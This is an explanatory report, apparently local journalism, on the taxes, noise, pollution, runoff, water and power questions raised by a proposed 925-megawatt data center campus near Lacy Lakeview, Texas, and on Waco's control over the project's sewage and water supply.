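Texas cities and counties can abate property taxes for up to 10 years. Lacy Lakeview doesn't appear to have offered Infrakey or CoreWeave an abatement. The city council in Plano, Texas, previously approved a tax rebate for CoreWeave's data center there on condition that the company invest at least $800 million a year for two years, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. The rebate seems to cover half of the city's tax on those improvements.

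Bosque County's experience with CyrusOne is another reason to treat the $50 million estimate with caution. County officials there agreed to an abatement and expect about $70 million over three decades from a 400-megawatt campus, according to the Tribune, or an average of $2.3 million a year. Infrakey's campus would have a little over twice the power, but the estimate for Lacy Lakeview is more than 20 times as high. City and county tax rates can differ considerably, and the Bosque figure includes years of abatement and presumably of falling taxable values. Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

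#### What the town would still gain

Lacy Lakeview could still gain substantially if the project fell well short of expectations. If the campus were worth half of the estimate, lost 60% of that value to depreciation, and the town waived half of the tax, the town would still collect $5 million a year. That would increase its present tax revenue by about three-quarters and pay for the sewer expansion in under four years.

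The more serious danger is that the town gets nothing, because the annexation fails or nobody builds the campus. Hodde, the city manager, told the Tribune that the town would still have to find a way to upgrade its infrastructure.

If the project succeeds, the $10 billion campus would make up about 94% of the town's tax base, so one tenant's departure or one successful appeal against an appraisal could wreck the budget. The town would be safer spending the money from the project on one-time repairs, such as sewers and streets, than hiring permanent staff or taking out large loans.

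The tax revenue wouldn't all be profit. Infrakey promised to pay the project's capital costs except for road work, according to the Tribune, which leaves open who would pay for the roads. It has also promised to pay for a plant to treat sewage for use in cooling. An engineering brief obtained by the Bridge estimated that running the plant would cost $1.3 million a year, and Waco officials have asked who would keep it running if Infrakey pulled out. But Draksharam told Goldman that the town might earn money by selling treated wastewater instead of paying to dispose of it.

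### What the county, the schools and the college would receive

McLennan County, the Connally school district and McLennan Community College could tax the campus even if Lacy Lakeview never annexed it, because they already tax unincorporated land. The Tribune reported that the project would be by far the county's biggest taxpayer and would pay the school district and the college "millions of dollars a year".

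Each cent of tax per $100 of value would raise $1 million a year on $10 billion of property. If the college charged 12 cents, for example, it would collect $12 million a year. People in and around Ross would share in the county's revenue, at least through county services, even without a deal between the two towns.

The Baylor Lariat noted that the county has its own reason to want the project's tax revenue, so it might not side with Ross. The county's share could be smaller if it granted an abatement, but Rick Tullis, who was unopposed in November's election for county judge, said he would oppose abatements for Infrakey. The county judge has one of five votes on the commissioners court, the county's governing body.

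#### How state school finance changes the district's gain

The Connally school district would probably levy the largest tax on the campus, but it couldn't keep most of the money. Texas calculates how much each district should have for daily running costs, based mainly on attendance. Local property tax counts toward that amount first, and the state pays the rest. If Connally's tax base grew by $10 billion, the state would reduce its aid as the local tax came in. Once the local tax exceeded the amount Texas had calculated, the state would take most of the excess to help fund schools elsewhere, a process called recapture.

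At an illustrative tax rate of 65 cents per $100, the campus would owe $65 million a year for the district's running costs. Most of that would save the state money or go to other districts rather than improve Connally's schools.

Connally would gain more from two parts of the tax. A district keeps what it raises to repay bonds for school buildings, so a 10-cent bond tax on the campus would provide $10 million a year. Connally could use the money for new buildings or to lower the bond tax rate for homeowners. Districts can also levy a small extra tax for running costs, and the first eight cents of it are exempt from recapture. On $10 billion, those eight cents would raise $8 million a year. Texas school districts can't grant the kind of tax abatement that cities and counties can, so this revenue is somewhat more secure.

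### Jobs and housing

The campus would probably create few permanent jobs for its cost. Meta's $1.2 billion data center in Temple, south of Waco, employs about 100 people full-time (Conroy, 2026, *Meta's Temple data center goes live amid community concerns over water use*). At the same ratio of jobs to investment, Infrakey's campus would employ about 830 people, but the actual number would probably be lower because a larger campus doesn't need proportionally more technicians and guards.

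OpenAI's enormous Stargate campus in Abilene supports the lower expectation. The Tribune cited a construction trade publication's estimate that the campus needed 1,500 workers to build and would need only about 100 to run. A developer near Harlingen, in South Texas, projects about 1,000 jobs from its data center project, but only about 360 would be data center jobs, and its website doesn't explain the rest.

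State policy doesn't require many jobs either. A large data center can qualify for an exemption from state sales tax by creating 20 jobs. The state expects the exemption to cost $3.3 billion in 2028–2029, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

The industry's statewide figures look much better. A report by PricewaterhouseCoopers found that Texas data centers supported 364,000 jobs in 2023 and generated $3.5 billion in state and local taxes, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. The firm prepared the report for the Data Center Coalition, an industry association. Dan Diorio, the coalition's vice president of state policy, told the Tribune that there were 61,060 direct jobs that year. So about five in six of the 364,000 jobs were elsewhere in the economy, such as at suppliers or in shops where data center workers spent their wages. Lacy Lakeview can't count on getting many of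 those jobs, because it is small and its suppliers and shops would have to compete with Waco's, a few miles away.

Construction would bring more work, but it could also raise rents. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) reported that data centers had "spurred a housing crisis" in Abilene and that some residents were still wondering when the benefits would arrive. Workers who come for a few years need housing and can often outbid local renters.

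The Waco area may have more room for the workers than Abilene did, and many could commute from Temple or farther away. But Infrakey's backers told Goldman that they hoped to finish within two years, which would bring the workers in all at once. Rents could rise as soon as they arrived, but Lacy Lakeview would collect most of its tax only after the buildings were built and equipped.

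## What would the data center mean for the people living next to it?

People in the roughly 200 homes around the site would live beside construction for two years or more, and then beside a large industrial campus. The amount of noise, air pollution, runoff, truck damage and light would depend heavily on how Infrakey built and ran the data center. Even a well-designed one would replace farmland, and the area would no longer be rural.

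Infrakey doesn't appear to have published a noise study, a drainage plan or a traffic plan. Hodde told KXXV that Lacy Lakeview would host an open house instead of town halls, and that some issues needed working out before anyone could give accurate answers. Delahunty reported that CoreWeave promised to be transparent with the neighbors when it announced its plans in December 2026. Until the companies release studies, the best evidence comes from other sites. Much of it is developers' models, permit limits and complaints, with few independent measurements.

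### Noise

Speakers at the December 2025 council meeting worried about what noise would do to people, pets and wildlife, according to KWBU. Mynarcik has warned about the noise at the opponents' weekly meetings. The Change.org petition *Stop Infrakey Data Center from building in Lacy Lakeview* (2025), which has 2,765 signatures, predicts "a hum of technology that never stops".

The hum comes mostly from cooling equipment. Duquesne University's *When the Hum Never Stops* cites figures of up to 85 decibels for a data center's cooling tower and 85 to 100 for each rooftop air handler. *Noise & Infrasound*, an explainer from the small city of Linn Valley, Kansas, notes that a reading next to a machine doesn't establish the level at a home. Opponents of data centers sometimes quote numbers like these as if they applied to nearby bedrooms.

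#### How loud would it be at a house?

The decibel scale is logarithmic. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Two identical machines are 3 decibels louder than one, and a hundred are 20 decibels louder than one.

Sound from a single small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, because the same energy spreads over four times the area. For any change in distance, the drop in decibels is 20 × log₁₀(new distance ÷ old distance).

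Infrakey hasn't announced a noise limit, but another developer, DC BLOX (2026), committed to no more than 65 decibels at the property line of its Indianapolis project. Suppose the noise at Infrakey's fence was also 65 decibels, with the machines 200 feet inside. Bob Beechner, the retired firefighter, lives about a quarter of a mile from the site, so his house would be about 1,520 feet from the machines, or 7.6 times as far away as the fence. The formula gives a drop of about 18 decibels, to 47. At the home and studio of Bryant Stanton, a stained glass artist who lives a mile away, the level would be about 36 decibels.

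The estimate for Beechner is probably too low, because a long row of machines acts more like a line than a point, and sound from a line falls by only 3 decibels each time the distance doubles. At that rate, the noise would reach him at 56 decibels. The real figure would probably be between the two estimates and change with the weather. On clear, still nights, warmer air above the ground can bend sound back down and carry it farther.

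A draft ordinance in Linn Valley would limit noise at the nearest home to 55 decibels by day and 45 at night, according to the City of Linn Valley. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guideline is a daily average of 55 decibels, calculated by adding 10 decibels to any noise at night, so a constant hum would meet it at about 49 decibels or less. Justified DataPower's *Raylan Data Center Noise Summary Report* (2026) found that modeled noise levels for a planned Kentucky campus met the federal guideline, including levels of 46 to 49 decibels at three nearby locations.

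| Location or limit | Decibels |
|---|---|
| House at Infrakey's fence, if the limit there were 65 | 65 |
| House a quarter of a mile away, if the machines act as a line | 56 |
| Linn Valley's draft limit, by day | 55 |
| Federal guideline, for a constant sound | About 49 |
| Three locations near the Kentucky campus (modeled) | 46 to 49 |
| House a quarter of a mile away, if the machines act as a point | 47 |
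| Linn Valley's draft limit, at night | 45 |

The noise at a house by the fence would be well over all of these limits. At Beechner's house it might meet the federal guideline, but he would still hear the campus. The countryside at night can be as quiet as 30 decibels, so 47 decibels would sound about three times as loud as what he is used to.

A limit at the fence also protects distant houses less than it seems to. If Infrakey moved the machines to 500 feet from the fence but ran louder ones, keeping the noise at the fence at 65 decibels, the noise at Beechner's house would rise from 47 to 54 decibels. Lacy Lakeview would do better to set the limit at people's homes, as Linn Valley's draft does. That draft also requires large data centers to be at least 1,000 feet from homes.

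Low-pitched noise may need its own limit. Most noise rules use "A-weighted" decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sounds because people hear them less well. A deep hum can meet the limit and still keep someone awake. The Kentucky developer analyzed low-pitched noise separately for its report.

#### What neighbors hear at other data centers

Some of the worst complaints come from places where gas turbines power the data center. In Sterling, Virginia, people half a mile from a Vantage data center can hear its turbines whine, according to E&E News' *One obstacle for Trump's AI power pledge*. The turbines always run, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the noise comes from them rather than the cooling.

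In Southaven, Mississippi, turbines power Colossus 2, the data center where SpaceXAI trains its chatbot. Scientific American reported that a $7 million sound wall there did little to muffle the noise in nearby homes. In June 2026, three residents sued the power plant's operator and others on behalf of more than 10,000 people, according to WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Court* (2026). The law firm says the parties in such disputes often disagree about how much data centers cause the effects neighbors describe. Lawsuits are also a slow remedy because neighbors usually file them after the noise has started.

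Data centers have also drawn noise complaints in Texas. Residents of Joppa, a Dallas neighborhood that has lived with heavy industry for decades, complained about a noisy new data center in September 2026, as Arauz Peña reported in *'Slap in the face'* (2026). In Hood County, neighbors of a cryptocurrency data center tried to form their own town after a long fight over noise. Its owner, MARA, told The Texas Tribune that it was committed to its health and safety standards and to "being good neighbors". But cryptocurrency sites may be a poor guide to Infrakey's campus. DC BLOX blames their hum on cheap cooling systems that use many fans. The company has an obvious interest in the distinction, but the distinction is plausible.

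Lacy Lakeview doesn't appear to have proposed a noise limit for the site. Wilson doesn't deny that the neighbors would lose some quiet. He grew up nearby and told Goldman that highway traffic now drowns out the cicadas, bullfrogs and crickets he used to hear from his back porch.

### Air pollution from a gas plant

The main air pollution risk is the 1.2-gigawatt gas plant, which Infrakey may have dropped. The City of Waco raised this risk in KXXV's *Questions remain over plans for $10 billion data center* and said any harm would affect neighboring communities.

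Burning gas is cleaner than burning coal, but a plant this size would still emit several harmful pollutants:

- **Nitrogen oxides** form when the heat of the flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. They irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog.
- **Fine particles**, or soot, can travel deep into the lungs.
- **Formaldehyde** comes from fuel that hasn't burned completely, and can cause cancer. The Texas Tribune also lists benzene among the risks.
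- **Ammonia** escapes from equipment that uses it to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

#### What a Texas permit allows

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues air permits, which cap how much of each pollutant a plant may emit. The closest match for Infrakey's proposal is Sandow Lakes, a Lee County plant also planned at 1.2 gigawatts. SL Energy's *Applicant's Response to Requests for Reconsideration and Requests for Contested Case Hearing* describes two combined-cycle turbines, which use their hot exhaust to generate more electricity. Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026) covers a different kind of plant, which Misae Gas Power proposed for a data center outside San Antonio.

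| | Sandow Lakes | Misae |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1,200 megawatts | 519 megawatts |
| Equipment | 2 combined-cycle turbines | 206 gas generators |
| Soot allowed per year | 153 tons | 133 tons |
| Soot allowed per 100 megawatts | 13 tons | 26 tons |
| Some other yearly limits | 460 tons of ammonia, 76 of sulfuric acid | 10 tons of formaldehyde |
| Time from application to permit | About 14 months | 22 days |

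Misae's permit allows about twice as much soot for each megawatt. If Infrakey built 1,200 megawatts of similar generators, a permit with the same ratios would allow about 310 tons of soot and 23 tons of formaldehyde a year. The choice of equipment could therefore matter to the neighbors as much as the plant's size.

The pollution people breathe at a particular house would depend on the wind, the height of the stacks and the pollution already in the air, so these limits alone don't show residents' exposure. A developer can model that exposure before construction, but Infrakey doesn't appear to have published a model.

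#### Would the neighbors get a say?

A large power plant normally needs an individual permit, and the company must tell the public it has applied. TCEQ's *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit* (2026), for a proposed gas plant near Grandview, shows the kind of notice Ross residents might see in a local newspaper. They could then comment and ask for a contested case hearing, which works much like a trial.

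People living next to the data center might not get a hearing. Neighbors of Sandow Lakes asked for one, but TCEQ refused and issued the permits in October 2025. Travis Brown, who speaks for the group and lives about four miles from the plant, told The Texas Tribune that the refusal took "literally 45 seconds". People living beside Infrakey's fence would probably have a stronger claim, because Texas reserves these hearings for people whom a project would affect differently from the general public.

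Some plants can avoid this process by using a standard permit, which has ready-made conditions for a whole class of equipment. Simon's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* (2026) reported that Texas had let AI data centers start up thousands of pollution sources without public notice or environmental reviews. Environmental Integrity Project's *A Pollution Footprint the Size of Texas* (2025) found that, at least twice, the state authorized a gas plant within 48 hours of the application.

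No published report mentions Infrakey applying for an air permit. The company could still have applied, since a standard permit might not come with a public notice. Concerned neighbors would need to keep checking TCEQ's records.

The plant matters to the wider Waco area because of the federal smog standard. The area risked failing that standard in the early 2010s, though KWBU reported that readings improved as older gas and coal plants closed. If the area failed it in the future, new factories would face stricter permits, even those with no connection to Infrakey.

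#### If there is no gas plant

Dropping the gas plant would remove most of the air pollution risk, but the campus might still have diesel generators for power cuts, which the petition warns about. It's unclear how many Infrakey would install, because its plan also includes batteries. Backing up all 925 megawatts would take more than 300 3-megawatt diesel generators. They would normally run only during tests and emergencies, so a rule to test a few at a time, on weekdays, would help a lot.

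### Runoff into White Rock Creek

White Rock Creek runs through Mynarcik's land, and she says parts of the land are in federal flood zones. She told Goldman that the project would mean concrete, asphalt and "21 buildings each the size of a Home Depot", and that the runoff would be "tremendous".

Soil and grass soak up some of the rain and slow the rest. Roofs and pavement quickly shed nearly all of it, so a creek rises higher and sooner after a storm.

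A typical Home Depot covers about 105,000 square feet, so 21 buildings of that size would cover about 50 acres, or a tenth of the site. Roads, parking lots, substations and equipment yards would add to this. For a rough estimate, suppose that Infrakey paved or roofed half of the 520 acres, that pasture sheds 30% of the rain in a 4-inch storm and that pavement sheds 95%:

- **Before construction:** The site receives about 56 million gallons of rain and sheds 17 million.
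- **After construction:** The grass half sheds 8.5 million gallons and the paved half sheds 27 million, for a total of about 35 million.

Runoff from the site would roughly double, increasing by about 18 million gallons. If Infrakey covered only a quarter of the land, the increase would be half as large. It would also be smaller if the ground were already soaked, because wet pasture sheds much more water than dry pasture.

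Mynarcik is right to worry, but engineers can deal with this problem by building detention ponds, which hold stormwater and release it slowly. Holding the extra 18 million gallons would take about 10 acres of ponds, nearly 6 feet deep, or around 2% of the site. The ponds would need to be ready before most of the paving is done, and a good plan would also keep construction mud out of the creek.

Infrakey has promised closed-loop cooling, which Goldman said was partly intended to reduce runoff. That could reduce the cooling water leaving the campus, but it wouldn't reduce runoff from rain. The project would probably need a state stormwater permit, and Lacy Lakeview could add its own flood-control rules if it annexed the site. Mynarcik may also have a remedy under the Texas Water Code, which bars landowners from diverting surface water in a way that damages someone else's property, but she would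 probably have to wait for a flood to prove the damage.

### Trucks and dust

Jaska expects thousands of trucks on small local and county roads that weren't designed for them. His estimate is reasonable. If the 21 buildings had concrete floors and foundations averaging a foot thick, the concrete alone would fill about 8,000 mixer trucks. Other trucks would bring steel, gravel, transformers and servers.

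Heavy trucks damage roads far more than cars do because wear rises with roughly the fourth power of the weight on each axle. A truck axle carrying 18,000 pounds bears nine times the load of a car axle carrying 2,000 pounds but causes about 6,500 times the wear.

Road work is not among the things Infrakey has offered to pay for. McLennan County could ask for repairs in return for a tax abatement, as Bosque County did, but Rick Tullis opposes giving Infrakey one. Any agreement could also set truck routes and keep trucks off the roads when school buses are running.

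Dust could be a problem too. Simon describes Omaira Garcia, a rancher in Abilene whose first sign of the project next door was clouds of dust. Crews can limit the dust by watering bare ground and paving the entrances early.

Most of this traffic should end when construction does, since few people work in a data center once it is running. But Infrakey plans to build in phases, and tenants replace their servers every few years, so the trucks might come back several times.

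### Light

Light has received less attention around Ross than noise or water, but it has come up elsewhere. Duquesne University cites a January 2026 lawsuit in which two opponents of a proposed data center campus in Colleton County, South Carolina, listed light among its likely harms.

Light pollution should be one of the easiest problems to prevent. The City of Linn Valley notes that data centers have few workers on site at night and don't need to floodlight the grounds to operate. Its draft ordinance would require shielded lamps that point downward. The buildings are usually too low to need aircraft warning lights, but the stacks of a gas plant might need them, and those lights can't be shielded because pilots have to see them.

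### What design can't change

#### The farmland

Jaska's son and cousin lease the land they farm and graze, so they could not stop its sale. They will have to leave when construction begins, no matter what Infrakey builds there. Mynarcik's family would keep its 79 acres, but her son would be raising cattle next to an industrial site.

The petition also warns that the project would drive out deer, coyotes, roadrunners and jackrabbits. It describes the land as forest with "ancient trees", but Goldman saw open pasture. Pasture still supports wildlife, and trees planted along the fence wouldn't replace 520 acres of it.

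The site is a tiny part of McLennan County's farmland, so the effect on food production would be small. The loss would fall mainly on a few families and on people who chose to live there for the view and the quiet. If the project went ahead, Jared Cronin told the Tribune, "I think we'll be selling out and moving out farther." Tullis would rather see data centers in industrial parks, where fewer people would lose this kind of setting.

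#### What the neighbors' homes would be worth

Cronin's plan depends on what a buyer would pay. A data center could lower the price of nearby homes by making them noisier and less attractive, and fear of the project might put off buyers years before it opened. The data center could also raise the price of some land if other developers wanted to build near the same transmission lines.

Kertscher and Kiefer, writing in Urban Milwaukee, found both hopes and fears near a Wisconsin data center. One home with a market value of $258,000 sold for $895,000 because it was in the project's way. The seller moved a mile away and still sees the data center every day. Neighbors who got no offer worried that their homes would lose value.

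Most people around Ross are in the second position. Infrakey already owns its 520 acres and has no obvious need to buy their houses. But it may need land or easements for pipes, and Lacy Lakeview needs the consent of landowners along its corridor, so a few people might be able to bargain.

There is little independent evidence on how large the loss might be. George Mason University has studied home values near data centers in Virginia, but a reader commenting on FXBG Advance, a local news site, objected that the study didn't disclose its funding. Results from Virginia's suburbs also might not apply to Ross, because suburban buyers may care mostly about the commute and the schools, while someone buying 10 acres outside Ross is paying largely for the countryside.

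Neither Infrakey nor Lacy Lakeview appears to have offered to protect the neighbors against a fall in home prices. One option would be a guarantee to buy nearby homes at their value before the announcement, or to pay the difference if they sold for less. If each of the 200 homes were worth $400,000 and lost 10% of its value, the total loss would be $8 million, less than a thousandth of the project's $10 billion cost.

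## Where would the water and power come from, and who controls them?

Infrakey plans to cool the campus mainly with treated sewage and power it mainly from the Texas grid. Neither mayor controls these supplies. Waco owns the regional sewer system and has the right to provide water and sewer service at the site. The power depends on two electric cooperatives and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state.

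### Why the computers need water

A campus that draws 925 megawatts of electricity gives off about 925 megawatts of heat, day and night. If the cooling stopped, the chips would have to shut down within minutes to avoid damage.

With evaporative cooling, warm water trickles through a tower while fans blow air past it. Some of the water evaporates and carries heat away, and the rest returns to the building cooler. Evaporating one gallon removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. The operator has to replace the evaporated water, and also drain and replace some of the remaining water because minerals build up in it.

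Closed-loop cooling circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes between the chips and the outdoors. KWBU reported that the system may need millions of gallons to fill but far less afterwards.

The loop only carries the heat outside, though, where other equipment has to release it. That equipment could be a dry cooler, a large radiator with fans that uses almost no water, or an evaporative tower, which uses a lot. A "closed-loop" system can include either, so Infrakey's promise to use one doesn't determine how much water the campus would need. Goldman found that project documents and public statements still described plans to use several million gallons a day.

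Dry coolers use more electricity than evaporative towers and work worst on hot afternoons. Their extra fans can add to the noise. As a compromise, many designs use dry cooling for most of the year and water when it's hot.

### Why the water estimates differ so much

Infrakey and Lacy Lakeview have given at least five figures:

| Date | Gallons a day | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 15–16 million | The full campus, in the MOU |
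| December 2025 | Up to 20 million | Peak use with the gas plant running, according to Wilson |
| December 2025 | Under 3 million | Expected use, according to Draksharam |
| Spring 2026 | About 2 million | The full campus, according to Draksharam |
| Spring 2026 | About 300,000 | The first phase, according to Draksharam |

The MOU's water figure is about half of what Waco uses on an average day, according to KWBU. Lacy Lakeview bought 18.7 million gallons from Waco in December, Texas Scorecard reported, so the campus could use nearly as much water in a day as the town does in a month.

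Draksharam told KWBU that the 15–16 million gallons was the capacity of the new water infrastructure, and that the campus would use much less. But Texas Scorecard, paraphrasing the MOU, reported that the project would "use and reuse" that amount. If the paraphrase is accurate, the figure may count the same water each time it circulates. Either explanation would make the real demand smaller than the figure suggests.

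A rough calculation suggests that the high figures would be realistic for a campus cooled by evaporation. Removing 925 megawatts of heat would evaporate about 9 million gallons of water a day. Replacing the water that operators drain to control minerals would raise that to about 11 million. A 1.2-gigawatt gas plant with steam turbines and cooling towers might evaporate another 6 million. The total would be about 17 million gallons a day, which is between the MOU's figure and Wilson's peak.

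Evaporating Draksharam's 2 million gallons could remove less than a quarter of the campus's heat, so his estimate in effect assumes that dry coolers would remove most of the heat. This is plausible because some modern chips can be cooled with fairly warm liquid, which dry coolers can supply even in a Texas summer. But CoreWeave, the prospective tenant, may want a different system.

It's also unclear whether the 2 million gallons is an average or a maximum. If it's a yearly average and the campus used water mostly in hot weather, demand in August could be much higher. Sewage arrives at a fairly steady rate all year, so Infrakey might need large storage ponds or a second source for the summer.

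The water estimate for the first phase is low compared with the estimate of two million gallons a day for 925 megawatts. The larger estimate works out to about 2,200 gallons per megawatt, but 300,000 gallons for the first phase's planned 300 megawatts would be only 1,000 per megawatt. The two would nearly agree if the smaller estimate covered just the first 150 megawatts. In that case, all 300 megawatts would need roughly 600,000 gallons a day.

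### How sewer mining would work

Sewer mining means taking raw sewage out of a city's mains and cleaning it near the place that needs the water. The Waco Bridge described most of Infrakey's plan, which would work roughly like this:

1. Infrakey would tap the sewers in Lacy Lakeview and, for more volume, in Waco. That sewage normally flows to Waco's central treatment plant on the Brazos River.
2. Pumps would push the sewage miles uphill to the site, through new mains and some existing lines that Infrakey would convert.
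3. A new plant would treat up to 2 million gallons a day. It would need a permit from TCEQ, the state's environmental agency.
4. The treated water would go into the cooling system, where much of it would evaporate.
5. Infrakey would have to dispose of the sludge from the treatment plant and the salty water from the cooling system. It doesn't appear to have announced how.

The company hopes to get nearly all of its cooling water this way. The idea is sound in principle, since cooling towers don't need drinking water and sewage is available even in dry years. But cooling evaporates treated water that Waco could otherwise sell to someone else or return to the Brazos.

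#### Is there enough sewage?

Lacy Lakeview produces about 250,000 gallons of sewage a day, Draksharam told the Bridge in spring 2026. That is 50,000 gallons less than he estimated the first phase would need. If all 300 megawatts needed 600,000 gallons a day, the shortfall would be 350,000. For the full campus, it would be 1.75 million, seven times what the town produces.

Infrakey has changed its position on when the project would need Waco's sewage. In December 2025, Draksharam and Wilson told KWBU that the town produced enough for the earliest phase and that working with Waco was part of the longer-term plan. By spring, the project needed Waco's sewage from the beginning.

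The 250,000 figure is surprisingly low. The town bought about 600,000 gallons of water a day in December, when people water their lawns less, so most of it should have ended up in the sewers. Leaking pipes or homes with septic tanks might explain some of the difference. Draksharam may also have counted only the sewage that Infrakey could easily reach.

The low figure also makes it unclear why Wilson called the sewer main "basically full." A 15-inch main can typically carry more than a million gallons a day, even on a gentle slope. If this one carries only 250,000 gallons on a dry day, it probably fills during storms, when rain leaks into old pipes. Sewer mining would then help only if Infrakey withdrew sewage upstream of the full stretch and could handle a sudden surge.

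#### What it would cost

Environmental Systems Group (ESG), the engineering company working on the plan for Infrakey, estimates that the plant would cost $1.3 million a year to run. At full size, that is about $1.80 per 1,000 gallons, which is cheap for treated water.

Building the system would cost far more. Waco is spending $78 million to expand its Bull Hide Creek treatment plant from 1.5 million to 4 million gallons a day, according to The Waco Bridge. That's about $31 for each gallon of new daily capacity. At that rate, a plant treating 2 million gallons a day would cost about $62 million, not counting pipelines and pumps. That would be a small part of the $10 billion project, but nearly ten times Lacy Lakeview's yearly tax revenue.

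Infrakey has promised to pay for all of it. Waco's officials still think the filtration technology is too expensive and worry about who would run the plant if the company left. In the simplest case, the plant could close, because the cooling demand would be gone and the sewage could flow to Waco's plant again. But Wilson has argued to Waco that the project would let the city delay spending on its own system. If Waco delayed that spending and Infrakey then left, the city could be short of treatment capacity. Waco could protect itself by asking for a bond large enough to cover the missing capacity as well as the running costs.

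### What Waco controls

Waco controls the project's water in several ways, and leaving the city's extraterritorial jurisdiction wouldn't change them:

- It owns the regional sewer system and the central treatment plant, and decides who can use the plant's treated water.
- State-approved maps put Infrakey's site in Waco's service area for both water and sewers.
- It supplies Lacy Lakeview's drinking water under a contract that also bars the town from using groundwater.

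Waco must provide water and sewer service in its service area, although it can set the price, The Waco Bridge reported. It has to take sewage away but doesn't have to pump any to a customer. So Waco could refuse to take part in sewer mining, but might find it harder to refuse an ordinary request for water. Three hundred thousand gallons a day would be about 1% of what Waco uses.

Texas has a process for releasing land from a utility's service area, but no published report mentions Infrakey applying for a release. Even if the company got one, it would still need a source of water.

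Lacy Lakeview's 50-page wastewater agreement with Waco doesn't specifically cover how the cities would approve sewer mining. Lacy Lakeview could argue that it may do as it likes with its own sewage before it reaches Waco's pipes. Waco could reply that it built the system expecting that sewage and the fees that come with it. Neither city seems to have made its legal position public. The argument could apply only to Lacy Lakeview's 250,000 gallons, because the rest would be Waco's.

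### What Waco's officials object to

Much of Waco's criticism is about how Infrakey and Lacy Lakeview have behaved. In December 2025, Bradley Ford, then Waco's city manager, told KWBU that the cities hadn't discussed sharing water for the project, even though its backers were already counting on Waco. In April 2026, Ford's successor, Ryan Holt, asked why engineers from the two sides hadn't been "in the same room" already if the project was so urgent. The engineers first met to discuss the details two weeks later, on 22 April.

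Waco's mayor, Jim Holmes, told KWBU that he would be open to working with a data center whose developer understood the permits and explained the plan to the public. He didn't think Infrakey had done that. Darius Ewing, a Waco council member, told the Bridge that the project would be "a poison pill" even if it recycled all its water correctly. An engineering study might satisfy Holmes but probably wouldn't change Ewing's mind.

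Draksharam has accepted the criticism about engagement. Wilson responds that Waco has little to lose. "We're not asking for a dime from Waco," he told the Bridge, arguing that the project would also reduce the load on Waco's sewers.

How much that is worth to Waco depends on when the city would otherwise run short of capacity. City of Waco's *North Brazos Wastewater Planning* indicates that it doesn't urgently need more. The city owns about 154 acres north of Waco for a possible future treatment plant, but its engineers estimate that the recent rerouting of a 27-inch sewer line delayed the need for the plant by about five years, to 2035 or later. That need depends mainly on growth around China Spring, northwest of the city, so taking sewage from Lacy Lakeview might not delay the plant any further.

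Waco could still benefit from a deal by charging for the sewage, requiring Infrakey to replace old mains along the route, or limiting the campus's total water use. *How data centers can be built more sustainably and become better neighbors* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) reports that experts think residents can use their concerns about water and energy to get companies to build more sustainably. In this dispute, Waco has much more bargaining power than Ross residents do.

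### What if Waco says no?

The alternatives are weak, at least for a campus that is supposed to open in 2027.

ESG's brief lists Lake Whitney, a reservoir northwest of Waco, as a backup water source. The Brazos River Authority and the US Army Corps of Engineers are studying whether to supply users with water that the lake has historically stored for hydropower. If they approve the change, users would need another three to five years to get state permits, a spokesperson for the river authority told the Bridge. Even if approval had come in December 2026, the water wouldn't have been available until about 2030. The spokesperson added that anyone listing the lake as a backup had done so without the authority's knowledge or a contract.

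The brief also lists wells, although Infrakey says it isn't pursuing groundwater. The Southern Trinity Groundwater District would have to approve any new use and find that enough water was available. Lacy Lakeview couldn't supply groundwater without changing its contract with Waco.

Two other sources would fit the first phase better, but both depend on Waco. A regional water plan that KWBU cited shows Lacy Lakeview buying 665,000 gallons of treated wastewater from Waco each day. Infrakey could use that water without building a sewage plant, but the cities would need to build a pipeline with neighboring Bellmead. The wastewater and the town's own sewage would together provide about 915,000 gallons a day, less than half of what the full campus would need.

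Lacy Lakeview also has drinking water to spare. Wilson told KWBU in November 2025 that the town used only 20% of its contracted water. The contract is for 2.1 or 2.6 million gallons a day, depending on the report, so the spare water could cover the first phase several times over. But using it would undercut Infrakey's promise to rely on sewage, and the site is in Waco's service area. Hodde told KXXV that the town wanted only effluent from Waco for the data center.

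### What has Waco decided since May 2026?

Waco doesn't appear to have approved or rejected the sewage plan. In May, Wilson hoped to reach an understanding with Waco within weeks, but neither city seems to have announced one by 5 December. ESG hadn't finished its feasibility study in May, so Waco may not have had a complete proposal to vote on.

At Waco's council meeting on 2 June, many members of the public spoke about data centers near Ross, and some questioned the developer's finances and its claims about water, according to the summary in Govly's *Business Session (June 2, 2026)* (2026). The summary lists no council decision on the project.

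The Waco Bridge's undated report *Lacy Lakeview council will consider recycling wastewater for data center* shows that Lacy Lakeview has continued to work on the idea. A council vote could commit only the town's own sewage.

Waco annexed the 154 acres for its possible treatment plant. Leh (2026) reported in August, in *Waco annexes Chalk Bluff land*, that the move had raised fears for the Brazos River. The city dates the annexation to September and is not designing a plant there. Nothing in its public plans connects the land with Infrakey.

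### The connection to the grid

The transmission lines across the site carry power at high voltage. To use it, Infrakey needs a substation to lower the voltage, a utility willing to serve it, and proof that the grid can handle the load.

The local utility is HILCO Electric Cooperative, according to Baxtel. Infrakey also needs Brazos Electric, which supplies power to local cooperatives. Singh told New Project Media that Infrakey had secured an initial 150 megawatts from Brazos Electric and was working with both cooperatives to "finalize the term sheet". A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before the full contract, so the deal was apparently not yet final. The 150 megawatts would cover half of the first phase and about 16% of the whole campus.

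Singh said work on the substation was under way and he hoped to finish it by late 2026. Both halves of the first phase would then get power by late 2027. No published report appears to confirm that the substation is complete. Baxtel lists the campus as planned for 2028, with expansions through 2031.

The substation is projected to cost $210 million, which Singh said would come through the project's public-private partnership. Lacy Lakeview is the public partner, and $210 million is about 32 years of its tax revenue. Infrakey has promised to cover all capital costs except road work, but the council should make sure that any binding contract leaves the whole bill with Infrakey or its tenant.

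### How Texas admits large power users

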